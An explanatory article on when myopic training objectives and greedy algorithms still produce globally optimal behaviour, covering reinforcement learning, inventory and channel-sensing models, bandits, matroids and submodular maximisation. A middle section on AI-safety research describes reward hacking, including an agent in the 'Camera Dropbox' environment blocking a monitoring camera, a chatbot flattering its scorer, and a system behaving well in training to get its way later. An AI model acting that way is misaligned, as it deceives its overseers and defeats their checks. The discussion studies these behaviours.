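# When myopic training objectives yield globally good behaviour in learned systems

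## What are a myopic objective and globally good behaviour?

In machine learning, a myopic objective is a training objective that credits an action only with the reward for that action and ignores whatever happens afterwards. The term comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn numerical rewards. Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole task, because early actions affect what is possible later. For example, a chess player who takes a pawn may lose the game as a result. Some systems trained on myopic objectives still behave well over the whole task, while others fail badly.

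### States, actions and returns

In the standard setting, described in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024), a controller observes the current state of a system, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both. The state then changes, and the loop repeats. In the book's example, a manager sets prices and orders stock. The state consists of the inventory and competitors' prices, the action is today's prices and orders, and the reward is today's profit. The problem is difficult because today's order changes tomorrow's inventory. The theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

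A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of rewards over an episode is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much at γ = 0.99. For the manager, γ is 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate, because next year's profit is worth that fraction of the same profit today.

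Two functions summarise what lies ahead. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a stated policy from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The two fit together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is an average over random outcomes. The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the later reward it leads to.

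Sargent and Stachurski illustrate both terms with a simplified version of McCall's 1970 model of job search. An unemployed worker with two periods left receives a wage offer W. She can accept it and earn W in both periods, or refuse it, draw unemployment benefit c, and choose between c and a new offer in the second period. With discount factor γ, accepting is worth W + γW, and refusing is worth c plus γ times the expected value of the better of c and the new offer. If the benefit is 10 and offers of 12 and 30 are equally likely, accepting an offer of 12 is worth 12 + 12γ and refusing it is worth 10 + 21γ. Refusing is better for any γ above 2/9, so a worker with ordinary patience waits.

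Finding the best policy is easy when there are only two periods, but most realistic problems are too large to solve by brute force. Sargent and Stachurski point out that a bookseller who stocks between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles has 11¹⁰⁰ possible inventories, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Such problems require shortcuts, and the most drastic is to look only one step ahead.

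### Setting the discount factor to zero

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, compares the ordinary objective with a myopic one. The ordinary objective selects the action with the highest total of immediate reward, r(s, a), and expected discounted later reward, while the myopic objective counts only r(s, a). This is the same as setting γ = 0, or giving the agent an optimisation horizon of one step. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps of reward that can influence the training of an action. With γ = 0, the job seeker takes the offer of 12 because 12 is more than 10.

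How short-sighted an objective with γ = 0 is depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. When a language model converses with a user, one step can be a complete response of many tokens (the word fragments it produces one at a time), so a single step may contain a long plan. A manager whose bonus depends on this week's profit and one whose bonus depends on this year's profit can both have γ = 0, with very different results for the firm.

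The smallest example that separates the two objectives has one decision. Action A pays 1 and ends the episode. Action B pays 0 now and 3 at the next step. Then

Q(A) = 1 and Q(B) = 0 + 3γ.

At γ = 0 the agent prefers A, because it values A at 1 and B at 0. The two actions tie at γ = 1/3, and the agent prefers B at any higher value. Without discounting, B is worth 3, so an agent with the myopic objective misses two thirds of the available reward. A longer delay raises the threshold. If the reward of 3 arrives after k steps, B is worth 3γᵏ, and γ has to exceed about 0.90 for a delay of ten steps and about 0.99 for a hundred.

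*Reward Tweaking* (2020) calls this threshold the critical discount factor, the smallest γ at which an agent that solves the discounted problem still gets the highest undiscounted total reward. In its example, the agent chooses between 0.5 now plus 0.5 at the next step and 0 now plus 2 at the next step, and the threshold is again 1/3. The paper treats this as a practical matter because people often care about the total, but learning methods typically work poorly with discount factors close to 1, so developers train on a discounted objective and then judge the result by the undiscounted sum. Some short-sightedness is therefore normal in reinforcement learning, and a myopic objective is the extreme case.

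According to *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), a small discount factor also makes algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the Q-function from experience, converge faster. The paper defines the "subjective discount" of a reward function as the smallest discount factor for which the designer's intended policy is optimal there and at every value up to the environment's own discount factor. Agents tended to learn faster from reward functions with a low subjective discount, though the correlation was imperfect.

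The phrase "at every discount factor" matters because an agent's preference between two plans can reverse more than once as the discount factor γ rises, so a longer horizon does not steadily improve behaviour. Suppose plan X gives rewards of 1, 0 and 5 over three steps, and plan Y gives 0, 5 and 0. The agent picks X at γ = 0 (1 to 0), Y at γ = 0.5 (2.5 to 2.25), and X again with no discounting (6 to 5). The myopic agent makes the right choice by luck, since it ignores the final reward of 5, while a moderately far-sighted agent makes the wrong one. In this case, the critical discount factor of *Reward Tweaking*, read literally, is 0, while the subjective discount of plan X is about 0.72.

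### The objective, the update and the reasoning

So far "myopic" has described the objective, which is the word's main sense. Writers also use it to describe how a system learns and how a trained system thinks, and switching between these senses causes much confusion.

Take learning first. Most modern systems improve by gradient steps. The training algorithm works out which small change to the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, would raise the objective fastest from where they now stand, makes that change, and repeats. Such an update is local: it compares the current policy only with its close neighbours. This has nothing to do with time. Let the agent in the A/B example choose B with probability p, so that its expected return is

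J(p) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 3γ.

The slope of J is 3γ − 1. At γ = 0.9 the slope is 1.7, so every small update makes B more likely. At γ = 0 it is −1, so every small update makes A more likely. The updates are small in both cases, and only the objective differs. A local update can therefore serve a far-sighted objective, at least here, where J is a straight line and the learner can't get stuck at a suboptimal local optimum.

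Short-sighted reasoning, or myopic cognition, is harder to define. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes it from myopic training, and says that the training may not produce the cognition and that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. The essay also distinguishes "reward", which the training process gives the agent, from "utility", which is whatever the trained agent is internally trying to get. An agent could receive rewards one step at a time and still come to pursue a distant goal.

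A later post, *how llms are and are not myopic*, divides the idea into three. A model with "cognitive myopia" makes no calculations about the future. One with "value myopia" may make them but places no value on future results. One with "consequence-blindness" chooses its outputs without regard to any effect they have on the world. A model can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a language model trained to predict the next move in the record of a chess game does better if it works out how the opponent will reply several moves later, even though its objective concerns only one move. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that agents trained with their own method can follow policies that work over long stretches despite a myopic objective, much as next-token prediction yields coherent paragraphs.

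*Open Problems with Myopia* offers a toy test for value-myopic agents. Pressing a button brings +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current episode presses. Pressing every time loses a net 9 per episode once the penalties begin, whereas never pressing loses nothing. The essay still wants agents that reliably press, even though this gives a lower total reward. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, and the worry is that a system could make the same trade by behaving well during training in order to get its way afterwards.

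### Two meanings of "good"

Good behaviour over a whole task can mean either a high return on the specified reward or what the designer actually wanted. In chess the two coincide, since winning is easy to define. Farquhar and colleagues note that the definition is looser in the video game StarCraft, where people might take for granted a limit on how many actions a player may perform per minute. They add that for open-ended work, such as conversation or operating a computer, it is hard to write any reward function that matches the designer's intention.

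Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent getting a high reward "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for telling a user what the user already believes. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were jointly necessary for that return and none of them would have been enough alone.

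Now suppose that choosing B means tampering with the scorer instead of doing good work, and that the broken scorer gives a reward of 3 at the next step. The rewards are the same as before, so an agent with γ above 1/3 still chooses B and so tampers, while an agent with γ = 0 still chooses A and receives 1. The short-sighted agent still has the lower specified return, 1 against 3, but it is the only one of the two that behaves as the designer wanted.

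Farquhar and colleagues implemented this twist in an environment called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and a penalty of 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. This is a multi-step hack because blocking the camera earns no reward by itself but is necessary to get the second reward. Without discounting, the reward for the extra box offsets the penalty for up to a hundred extra steps.

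A myopic objective alone would remove the agent's reason to block the camera, but also most of its reason to do the job. Until a box is one push from the hole, every move gets the same reward of −0.01, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second reward, an estimate of how much each move helps with later steps.

The A/B example can be relabelled to cover the main possibilities:

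| Where the rewards come from | Choice at γ = 0 | Choice at γ = 0.9 | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: A pays 1, B pays 3 later | A | B | B |
| A pays an honest 1, B gets its 3 by tampering | A | B | A |
| A gets its 1 by flattering the scorer, B pays an honest 3 later | A | B | B |
| Both honest, but B pays only 0.5 later | A | A | A |

The learner receives the same numbers in the first three rows, so it makes the same choices, and the rows differ only in what the designer wants. A short horizon helps when the unwanted behaviour takes several steps to set up. It doesn't prevent flattery that is rewarded immediately, and in the third row it makes matters worse because the reward for honesty comes later. In the last row it does no harm, because the best immediate action is also the best overall.

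The designer of a system for a real task is not told in advance whether a myopic objective will yield globally good behaviour. Which features of the task make the best next action also the best one in the long run? How much foresight can the reward for a single step contain, and how far can a designer trust it? Which learners that improve by small updates end up with the policy their objective ranks highest, and reason no further ahead than the objective requires?

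## When is the best next action also best in the long run?

A myopic policy maximises only the first term of the Q-function, the immediate reward, and ignores the second, the discounted value of the next state. It is still optimal if the second term is the same for every action, if both terms are highest for the same action, or if the second term varies too little between actions to change which one is best. Operations researchers have also found problems where a myopic policy becomes optimal once the analyst rewrites the reward for a single period. In all these results, the discount factor γ measures how much the designer cares about later rewards, and the question is whether ignoring them when choosing actions lowers the total discounted reward.

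### Actions that leave the future unchanged

The simplest case is the contextual bandit. In each round the agent sees a context, such as a patient's age and symptoms, chooses one of several options and receives a reward. The next context does not depend on the choice, so its expected value is some number v that is the same for every action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γv.

Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which one is highest. The greedy choice is therefore optimal at any discount factor, provided the agent knows the expected rewards.

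A bakery that throws away unsold bread has the same kind of problem. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 loaves. A loaf costs 4 to make, an unsold loaf costs 1 to dispose of, and each customer who leaves empty-handed costs 9. An extra loaf is worth baking if 9 times the chance that someone wants it exceeds 4 plus the chance that nobody does. The two sides are equal when each chance is one half, so the baker makes 50 loaves. The next day starts with an empty shelf however many loaves were sold.

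Mansourifard, Javidi and Krishnamachari (2017) note in *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* that the myopic policy is optimal for perishable goods when demand is independent from day to day. For a baker, say, it stays optimal when demand depends on earlier days' demand, as long as the baker always sees that demand, because today's baking does not affect tomorrow's customers. However, a baker who sells out does not learn how many more loaves would have sold. In the paper's model, the decision-maker learns the exact demand only after stocking more than customers wanted.

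In one small example, a baker faces demand of 0, 1 or 2 units a day, and each unit of difference between stock and demand costs 1. If demand was 0 yesterday and seven days remain, the optimal plan is to stock nothing for two days and then one unit a day until the exact demand is known. Stocking that unit on the third day raises the day's expected cost from 0.56 to 0.68, so a myopic policy wouldn't do it. But it also lets the baker find out whether demand is still 0, which on average cuts the next day's expected cost from about 0.65 to 0.31. With only three days left, the optimal plan is to stock nothing on all three. Stocking the extra unit doesn't affect demand, but it changes what the baker knows, which is part of the state.

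### Actions that also lead to the best state

Greedy choices can be optimal even when they do affect the future, if the action that pays most now also leads to the best position. Suppose the states have a ranking from worse to better with three properties:

- The highest immediate reward on offer never falls as the state improves.
- In each state, the greedy action leads to a next state at least as good as any other action does.
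- Acting greedily from a better state leads to a next state at least as good as acting greedily from a worse one.

The proof works backwards from the last step. There, the greedy action is optimal because nothing follows, and better states are worth at least as much by the first property. If both claims hold from step t + 1 onwards, then the greedy action at step t has the highest immediate reward and leads to a next state of the highest value. It therefore maximises both terms of the Q-function, so it is optimal. The first and third properties then make better states worth at least as much at step t too, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

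*Voluntary Renewable Programs* (Fan, Lin and Xu, 2026) applies a variant of this argument to an electricity company whose customers can pay extra for renewable power. The company wants to add as much renewable capacity as possible over several years, and regulation forbids it to carry money from one year to the next. The reward for a year is the capacity added, so the return is final capacity minus initial capacity. Let S(Q) be the largest capacity that the company can reach next year from capacity Q. If S never falls as Q rises, building the maximum every year is optimal. A company that does so never falls behind a rival that starts with the same capacity and follows a different plan, because it has at least as much capacity as the rival each year and can therefore reach at least as much the next.

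The condition that the slope of S is at least 0 can fail. Suppose a company with capacity 10 can grow to at most 12 in the first year, and in the second year can reach at most 13 from 12 but 14 from 11. A greedy company grows to 12 and ends with 13, while one that grows only to 11 in the first year can end with 14. This could happen in principle because more renewable power makes the grid cleaner, which reduces what customers will pay for a green tariff, and also raises the cost of running the system. Fan and colleagues therefore checked the condition numerically for a model of the New England grid. Using their estimates of costs and demand, they calculated that the slope was at least 0.768.

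### Rewriting the one-period reward

Some of the best-known results on myopic policies use "myopic" in a different sense. *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) calls an optimum myopic if it follows from the solution of a static, one-period problem, whose objective may differ from the original reward.

Sobel's conditions are that the reward is a sum of a state term and an action term, r(s, a) = L(s) + K(a), that the next state depends on the action but not on the current state, and that the agent can keep repeating the best static action. The proof regroups the return. Each state term after the first is a consequence of the previous action, so it can move back one step:

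G = L(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [K(aₜ) + γL(sₜ₊₁)].

L(s₀) is fixed, and the expected value of each bracket depends only on the action at that step. The agent therefore does best by repeating the action that maximises K(a) + γE[L(s′)].

The effect appears when the baker switches to selling tins that keep forever. Demand and costs are as before, except that storing an unsold tin overnight costs 1 and customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery, at a cost of 9 each. An extra tin still costs 4 today, but it saves buying one tomorrow, which is worth 3.8 at γ = 0.95, so its net cost is 0.2. The baker should therefore fill the shelf to 88 tins each morning, whereas minimising the day's raw cost would still mean stopping at 50.

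Arthur Veinott proved a general version of this inventory result in 1965, for several products and for demand that changes over time. Stock levels calculated one period at a time are optimal if the leftover stock never exceeds the next period's target. A constant target of 88 always meets this condition, since sales only reduce the stock. But if demand collapses after Christmas and the target drops to 30, the shop may be left with 60 tins, so a manager who looks ahead will order less in December.

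Such feasibility conditions are easy to get wrong. *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* (Köchel, 1985) shows by example that Sobel's assumptions were too weak, and offers ways to strengthen them so that a myopic policy is optimal from every initial state. Later papers widened the class of problems known to have optimal myopic policies. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) gives new conditions and applies them to fish farming and advertising competition, and *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* covers some models of revenue management and investment.

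These theorems show that optimising one step at a time is enough if the objective correctly values the state each step leads to. Reinforcement learning researchers pursue the same idea with shaped rewards. In Sobel's case, the structure of the problem determines that value exactly. The theorems do not justify training an agent on the raw reward with γ = 0, which would produce the shopkeeper who stocks 50 tins.

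### Discounting the future heavily

A myopic policy is also optimal if later rewards count for little enough. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R, and in every state the best immediate reward beats the next best by at least Δ. The rewards from the next step onwards are worth at least 0 and at most

γR + γ²R + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ).

Choosing a different action can therefore gain at most γR/(1 − γ) later, and it loses at least Δ now. Greedy is optimal if

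Δ ≥ γR/(1 − γ), or equivalently γ ≤ Δ/(R + Δ).

With R = 1 and Δ = 0.1, γ can be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. At that discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Since Δ cannot exceed R, the condition cannot hold for a discount factor above 1/2, but typical values in reinforcement learning are 0.9 or higher.

Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the task. If one action gives a reward of Δ now and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing now and R at every later step, the second is better whenever the discount factor γ exceeds Δ/(R + Δ). Any guarantee at realistic discount factors therefore has to rely on the structure of the task.

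### Choosing a radio channel

In channel sensing, a well-studied problem, whether the best next action is also best in the long run depends mostly on the problem's structure. A radio user wants to transmit on channels that their licensed users leave idle. There are n channels, and each is good (idle) or bad (busy) in every time slot. The user picks one channel per slot, checks it, and earns 1 if it is good. From one slot to the next, a good channel stays good with probability p₁₁ and a bad channel becomes good with probability p₀₁, with the same probabilities for every channel. The user sees only the chosen channel in each slot, so the state of the problem is a list of beliefs, the probability that each channel is good. A myopic user picks the channel with the highest belief.

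The simple conditions above don't settle whether the myopic policy is optimal here, because checking a channel both earns a reward and gives the user information. In *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007) found that if channel states are positively correlated over time (p₁₁ ≥ p₀₁), the myopic policy is to stay on a channel while it is good and, when it turns bad, move to the channel visited longest ago. The user needs to know only which of the two probabilities is larger. Zhao and colleagues proved that this policy is optimal for two channels and conjectured that it is optimal for more.

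Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008) proved the conjecture under positive correlation in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, for any number of channels, with or without discounting. The central step compares two users who move around the same circle of channels, one starting a place ahead. Each stays on a good channel and moves on from a bad one, and both face the same sequence of channel states. If the follower catches up after meeting one extra bad slot, the two behave identically from then on. Before that, every bad slot the follower meets matches one that the leader met at least as early. The follower therefore never ends up more than one reward behind. In the deciding comparison, the greedy choice earns exactly one more reward in the current slot, which at least offsets any later loss.

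Under negative correlation, a good channel is less likely than a bad one to be good in the next slot. Ahmad and colleagues showed that the myopic policy is still optimal with up to three channels, or with any number if the discount factor is at most 1/2. For the second result, they use the earlier discounting argument, reducing the comparison to one between a certainly good channel and a certainly bad one, so that Δ = R = 1.

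They found a counterexample with four channels and no discounting. The beliefs are 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₀₁ = 0.9, and four slots remain. The myopic policy picks the 0.99 channel first and earns 2.401863 on average. Picking the 0.98 channel first and then following the myopic policy earns 2.402968. The myopic policy is therefore not optimal, but the difference is less than 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues also report that the loss was minimal in the failures they found and tended to shrink as the number of slots grew.

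The result also depends on what earns the reward. In Wang and Chen (2011), *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access*, the user checks several channels per slot but can transmit on only one, so the reward is 1 if at least one checked channel is good. Myopic sensing can then be suboptimal even under positive correlation. In their example, the user checks three of six channels in each of two slots, with beliefs of 0.99, 0.5, 0.4, 0.39, 0.25 and 0.25. Since the first channel is almost certainly good, the third pick adds almost nothing to the immediate reward. Checking the 0.39 channel and saving the 0.4 channel for the next slot is better, though by less than 0.0001. Earlier work had shown that the myopic choice is optimal if the user can transmit on every good channel it finds. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel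 Access* (2013) treats both versions in one framework and attributes the failures to the extra chance to explore when a user can check more channels than it can use.

### When waiting makes a resource more valuable

The channel-sensing failures are tiny, but greedy choices can do more damage when they use up something that would be worth more later. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, study a sender, such as a health authority, who gradually learns whether a product is good and wants people to adopt it as early as possible. People adopt the product once their estimate of the probability that it is good reaches some threshold. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the greedy rule maximises the chance of adoption in the current period.

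In the two-period example, the product is good with probability 1/2 and the threshold is 0.72. The sender receives a signal that is right 75% of the time in the first period and another that is right 80% of the time in the second. Adoption is worth 1 in the first period and w in the second. The greedy rule is optimal for w up to about 0.618. For w between about 0.618 and 0.955, the sender should persuade less often in the first period than it could, and for higher w it should say nothing in that period.

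More information in the future does not always strengthen the case for waiting. Acting greedily is optimal for every w if the second signal is worthless, but also if it is perfect.

For longer problems, Arieli and colleagues let the sender's belief move up or down a grid at random. They prove that the greedy rule is optimal for any discount factor up to 1/2 if the grid is evenly spaced and includes the threshold. For any discount factor above 1/√2 (about 0.71), they prove that the rule is not optimal on a fine enough grid for some senders who start with partial information.

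In their counterexample, the sender either knows that the product is good or holds a belief two grid steps below the threshold. The sender can recommend adoption in all of the certain cases and some of the doubtful ones, as long as the average belief across the recommended cases reaches the threshold. After one period, some of the doubtful cases have moved to one step below the threshold, so each certain case can offset twice as many of these. A greedy sender uses up the certain cases before this happens. Arieli and colleagues leave open what happens between 1/2 and 0.71, and whether the greedy policy can fail for a sender who starts with no private information.

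### Learning the rewards while acting

A contextual bandit with known expected rewards is the easiest case for a myopic policy. The task becomes difficult when the agent has to learn those rewards from its own choices, because it can improve its estimate of an option's reward only by trying that option.

In an example with two options and no context, option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and option B gives the same reward with probability 0.7. A greedy learner tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, A succeeds on its first trial and B fails. B's average is then 0, and A's can never fall back to 0 after a success, so the learner never tries B again. It gets 0.2 less reward per round on average than it would from B, and more data doesn't help because all of it concerns A. Other unlucky sequences can have the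 same effect, so 15% is a lower bound on the chance of getting stuck.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. Ahmad and colleagues recall a result John Gittins proved in the 1970s for bandits in which an option's state changes only when the agent picks it. Each option has an index that depends only on its own state, and always picking the option with the highest index maximises the expected discounted return. This choice is still greedy, but the index includes the value of what the agent might learn. In channel sensing, the unobserved channels keep changing, so picking the highest Gittins index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in general.

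In some tasks, contexts vary enough that a learner gathers data on every action just by choosing whichever looks best in each context. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2021) shows this, motivated partly by medical trials, where giving a patient a treatment that looks worse may be unethical. Suppose each patient has a single measurement x, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and two treatments have expected benefits of ax and bx for unknown numbers a and b. If the learner estimates that a is larger, it gives the first treatment to patients with positive x and the second to patients with negative x. If it estimates the reverse, it swaps them. Either way, each treatment goes to about half of the patients, so both estimates keep improving without deliberate exploration.

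Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi call the general condition covariate diversity. It requires, roughly, that however the current estimates divide the patients between two treatments, the patients on each side still vary in every direction that matters for the prediction. They prove that under this condition, with two treatments, linear rewards and some further technical assumptions, the greedy learner's total loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate.

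The condition rules out some ordinary cases. If one of two treatments can be better for everybody by a fixed amount, an unlucky start can make either one look worse for every patient, and the learner may abandon it, as in the example without contexts. If a third treatment is added to the one-measurement example, the treatment with the middle estimate never looks best for anyone, so the learner never corrects that estimate, even if the treatment is actually best for half of the patients. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi therefore also propose the Greedy-First algorithm, which acts greedily at first and starts to explore only if its estimates do not seem to be converging.

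## When does building a solution greedily work in combinatorial problems?

A combinatorial problem asks for the best way to put together pieces from a fixed list, such as roads for a delivery route or items for a suitcase. A greedy algorithm adds one piece at a time, always the one with the highest score, and never removes a piece. In the simplest versions, nothing is random and the algorithm knows every value from the start. Greedy choices can still go wrong because the pieces have to fit together, so each choice rules out some later ones.

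Suppose a firm must give two workers one job each. Ann would earn the firm 10 on the first job and 9 on the second, while Bob would earn it 9 on the first and nothing on the second. A greedy manager gives Ann the first job, which leaves Bob with the second, and the firm earns 10. Swapping their jobs would earn it 18. Edmonds (1971), in *Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm*, remarks that anyone who has taught this assignment problem has probably had students propose the greedy method.

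In the Q-function, the immediate reward is the value of the piece being added, and the later reward is the most that other pieces can still add. The later reward is not discounted, because only the finished solution matters. Giving Ann the first job is worth 10 + 0 = 10, and giving her the second is worth 9 + 9 = 18.

### Spanning trees and matroids

Greedy choices are always optimal in the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns. The greedy rule is to go through the cables from cheapest to most expensive, laying each one unless it would close a loop. Suppose the possible cables between four towns cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D, 5 for B–D and 6 for A–D. The rule lays A–B and B–C, skips A–C because A and C are already connected, and lays C–D. The total cost is 7, the lowest possible.

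Early choices restrict later ones here too, since the first two cables rule out the third, but the restriction never does any harm. Any k cables that form no loop connect n towns into n − k separate clusters. A larger loop-free set leaves fewer clusters, so at least one of its cables joins two clusters of the smaller set. The company can add that cable to the smaller set without closing a loop.

Mathematicians have a general name for problems like this. Call a set of pieces feasible if the pieces fit together, whether or not the solution is finished. The feasible sets form a matroid if they have two properties:

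- Any part of a feasible set is also feasible.
- If A and B are feasible and B has more pieces, then A can take in some piece of B that it lacks and remain feasible. This is the exchange property.

Edmonds uses an equivalent definition, which requires all maximal feasible subsets of any given group of pieces to have the same size. A feasible subset is maximal if adding any other piece from the group would make it infeasible.

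The greedy algorithm is optimal for every assignment of values to the elements exactly when the feasible sets form a matroid (the Rado–Edmonds theorem). The textbook chapter *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope* credits Richard Rado (1957) with the proof that greedy works on every matroid, and David Gale (1968) and Edmonds with the converse.

The proof of the first half compares greedy's pieces with those of any rival feasible set, both listed from most to least valuable. If the rival's k-th piece were worth more than greedy's k-th piece, then all of the rival's first k pieces would be worth more than greedy's k-th piece. By the exchange property, one of them would fit with greedy's first k − 1 pieces, so greedy would have picked that one instead. Greedy's piece is therefore worth at least as much as the rival's in every position. Greedy also can't run out of pieces before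 the rival, because the exchange property guarantees that another piece could be added.

For the converse, suppose the exchange property fails, so that B has more pieces than A but no piece of B outside A can be added to A. Give each piece of A a value of 1.01, each other piece of B a value of 1, and everything else a value of 0. Greedy takes all of A and can then add nothing of value. If A has fewer than 100 pieces, B is worth more. So outside matroids, at least one set of values always makes greedy suboptimal, though it may be optimal for many others.

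Greedy can fail when two rules are combined, even if it works under each rule alone. "At most one job per worker" gives a matroid by itself, and so does "at most one worker per job", but together they give the assignment problem, where greedy earned 10 instead of 18. Edmonds found an efficient algorithm for problems that combine two matroids, though it is much more complicated than greedy. It does not cover the one-way version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest route through a list of cities, because that problem combines three matroids: the route may contain no loop, at most one road may lead into each city, and at most one may lead out.

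### Packing a knapsack

The exchange property can also fail because pieces differ in size. Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 7, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 5. A greedy packer takes the first item whether it ranks items by value or by density (value per kilogram), since 7/6 is more than 1. Neither of the other items fits in the remaining 4 kilograms, so the total is 7. The two lighter items would have fitted exactly and been worth 10.

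The set with only the heavy item has fewer items than the set with the two lighter ones, but neither lighter item can be added to it. Greedy by density falls short here because whole items leave space empty. If the packer could cut the items up, it would be optimal, taking the whole heavy item and 4 kilograms of a lighter one for a total of 11.

Korte and Hausmann studied how far greedy by value can fall short of the optimum when the feasible sets are not a matroid. Within any group of pieces, some feasible sets cannot be extended with another piece from the group. The group's ratio is the size of the smallest such set divided by the size of the largest. Greedy always gets at least the lowest ratio over all groups, as a fraction of the optimum. In the knapsack example the sizes are 1 and 2, so greedy must get at least half of the optimum, and it gets 70%.

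In the 0-1 knapsack problem, choosing items greedily by density (value per unit weight) can fall far short of the optimum. Suppose the capacity is 10, one item weighs 1 and is worth 2, and another weighs 10 and is worth 10. The greedy method takes the first item, has no room for the second, and gets a fifth of the optimum. The usual fix is to compare the greedy result with the single most valuable item that fits and keep the better one, which is always worth at least half of the optimum.

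### Diminishing returns

So far each piece has had a fixed value, but often a piece is worth less if similar ones are already in place. Suppose a city can afford two air-quality sensors. Site A covers 40 homes, site B covers 40 others, and site C covers 41, of which 21 are also covered by A and 20 by B. The greedy algorithm picks C first and then B, which adds 20 homes, for a total of 61, whereas A and B together cover 80.

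Greedy gets 76% of the optimum here, and it can never do much worse in problems of this type. The number of homes covered is a submodular function, which means that it has diminishing returns. Formally, a function f is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every piece e outside B,

f(A + e) − f(A) ≥ f(B + e) − f(B).

Suppose also that adding a piece never lowers f, that the empty set is worth 0, and that the only constraint is a limit of k pieces. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy algorithm then gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum.

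The proof follows the gap between greedy's current value and the optimum. If greedy added all k pieces of the best solution to what it has, it would close the whole gap. By diminishing returns, the pieces would add at least as much in total if each were the next one added. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the gap, and greedy's actual choice is at least as good. Each step thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps

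remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · optimum ≤ optimum/e.

The guarantee is 75% with two pieces and 65% with ten. It improves quickly if greedy can use more pieces than the solution it is compared with. With five times as many, greedy reaches more than 99% of that solution's value.

Trying every option for the first few pieces raises the greedy guarantee only slightly. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed algorithms that start from every possible set of q pieces and complete each one greedily. With a limit of ten pieces, plain greedy guarantees 65% of the best possible value, trying every first piece guarantees 69%, and trying every first pair guarantees 73%. Each piece added to the starting set multiplies the computation by roughly the number of pieces available. They proved that no algorithm with the same order of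 computation can guarantee more.

The guarantee no longer holds if pieces are worth more together than apart. Suppose two halves of a banknote are worth nothing separately and 10 together, and a coin is worth 1. A greedy collector who may take two objects takes the coin first and ends with 1 instead of 10. Diminishing returns rule out cases like this, where a first step adds no value until a second one completes it.

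### Choosing after seeing the results

In many problems the algorithm learns something after each choice. For example, the city may find that a sensor is broken and take this into account when it places the next one. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the 1 − 1/e guarantee to such problems. Its adaptive greedy policy picks the piece with the highest expected benefit given everything seen so far, observes the result and repeats.

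The main condition is that a piece's expected benefit never rises as the policy picks more pieces and sees their results. Suppose each sensor works with probability p, independently of the others. Before the city places any sensors, one at site B would add 40p homes on average. After the city places one at C, B would add 20p if the sensor at C works and still 40p if it is broken. Golovin and Krause showed that the condition also holds for some versions of two other problems, choosing which people to give free samples so that they influence their friends and choosing which examples to label when training a classifier. If adding a piece also never lowers the expected total, adaptive greedy gets at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy gets.

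The scores can be approximate. If the policy always picks a piece with at least half of the highest available expected benefit, it still gets at least 39% of the optimum. If each choice is within ε of the best, the policy falls at most kε below exact greedy's guarantee. The result is therefore useful when a policy has to estimate benefits from samples or starts with somewhat wrong probabilities.

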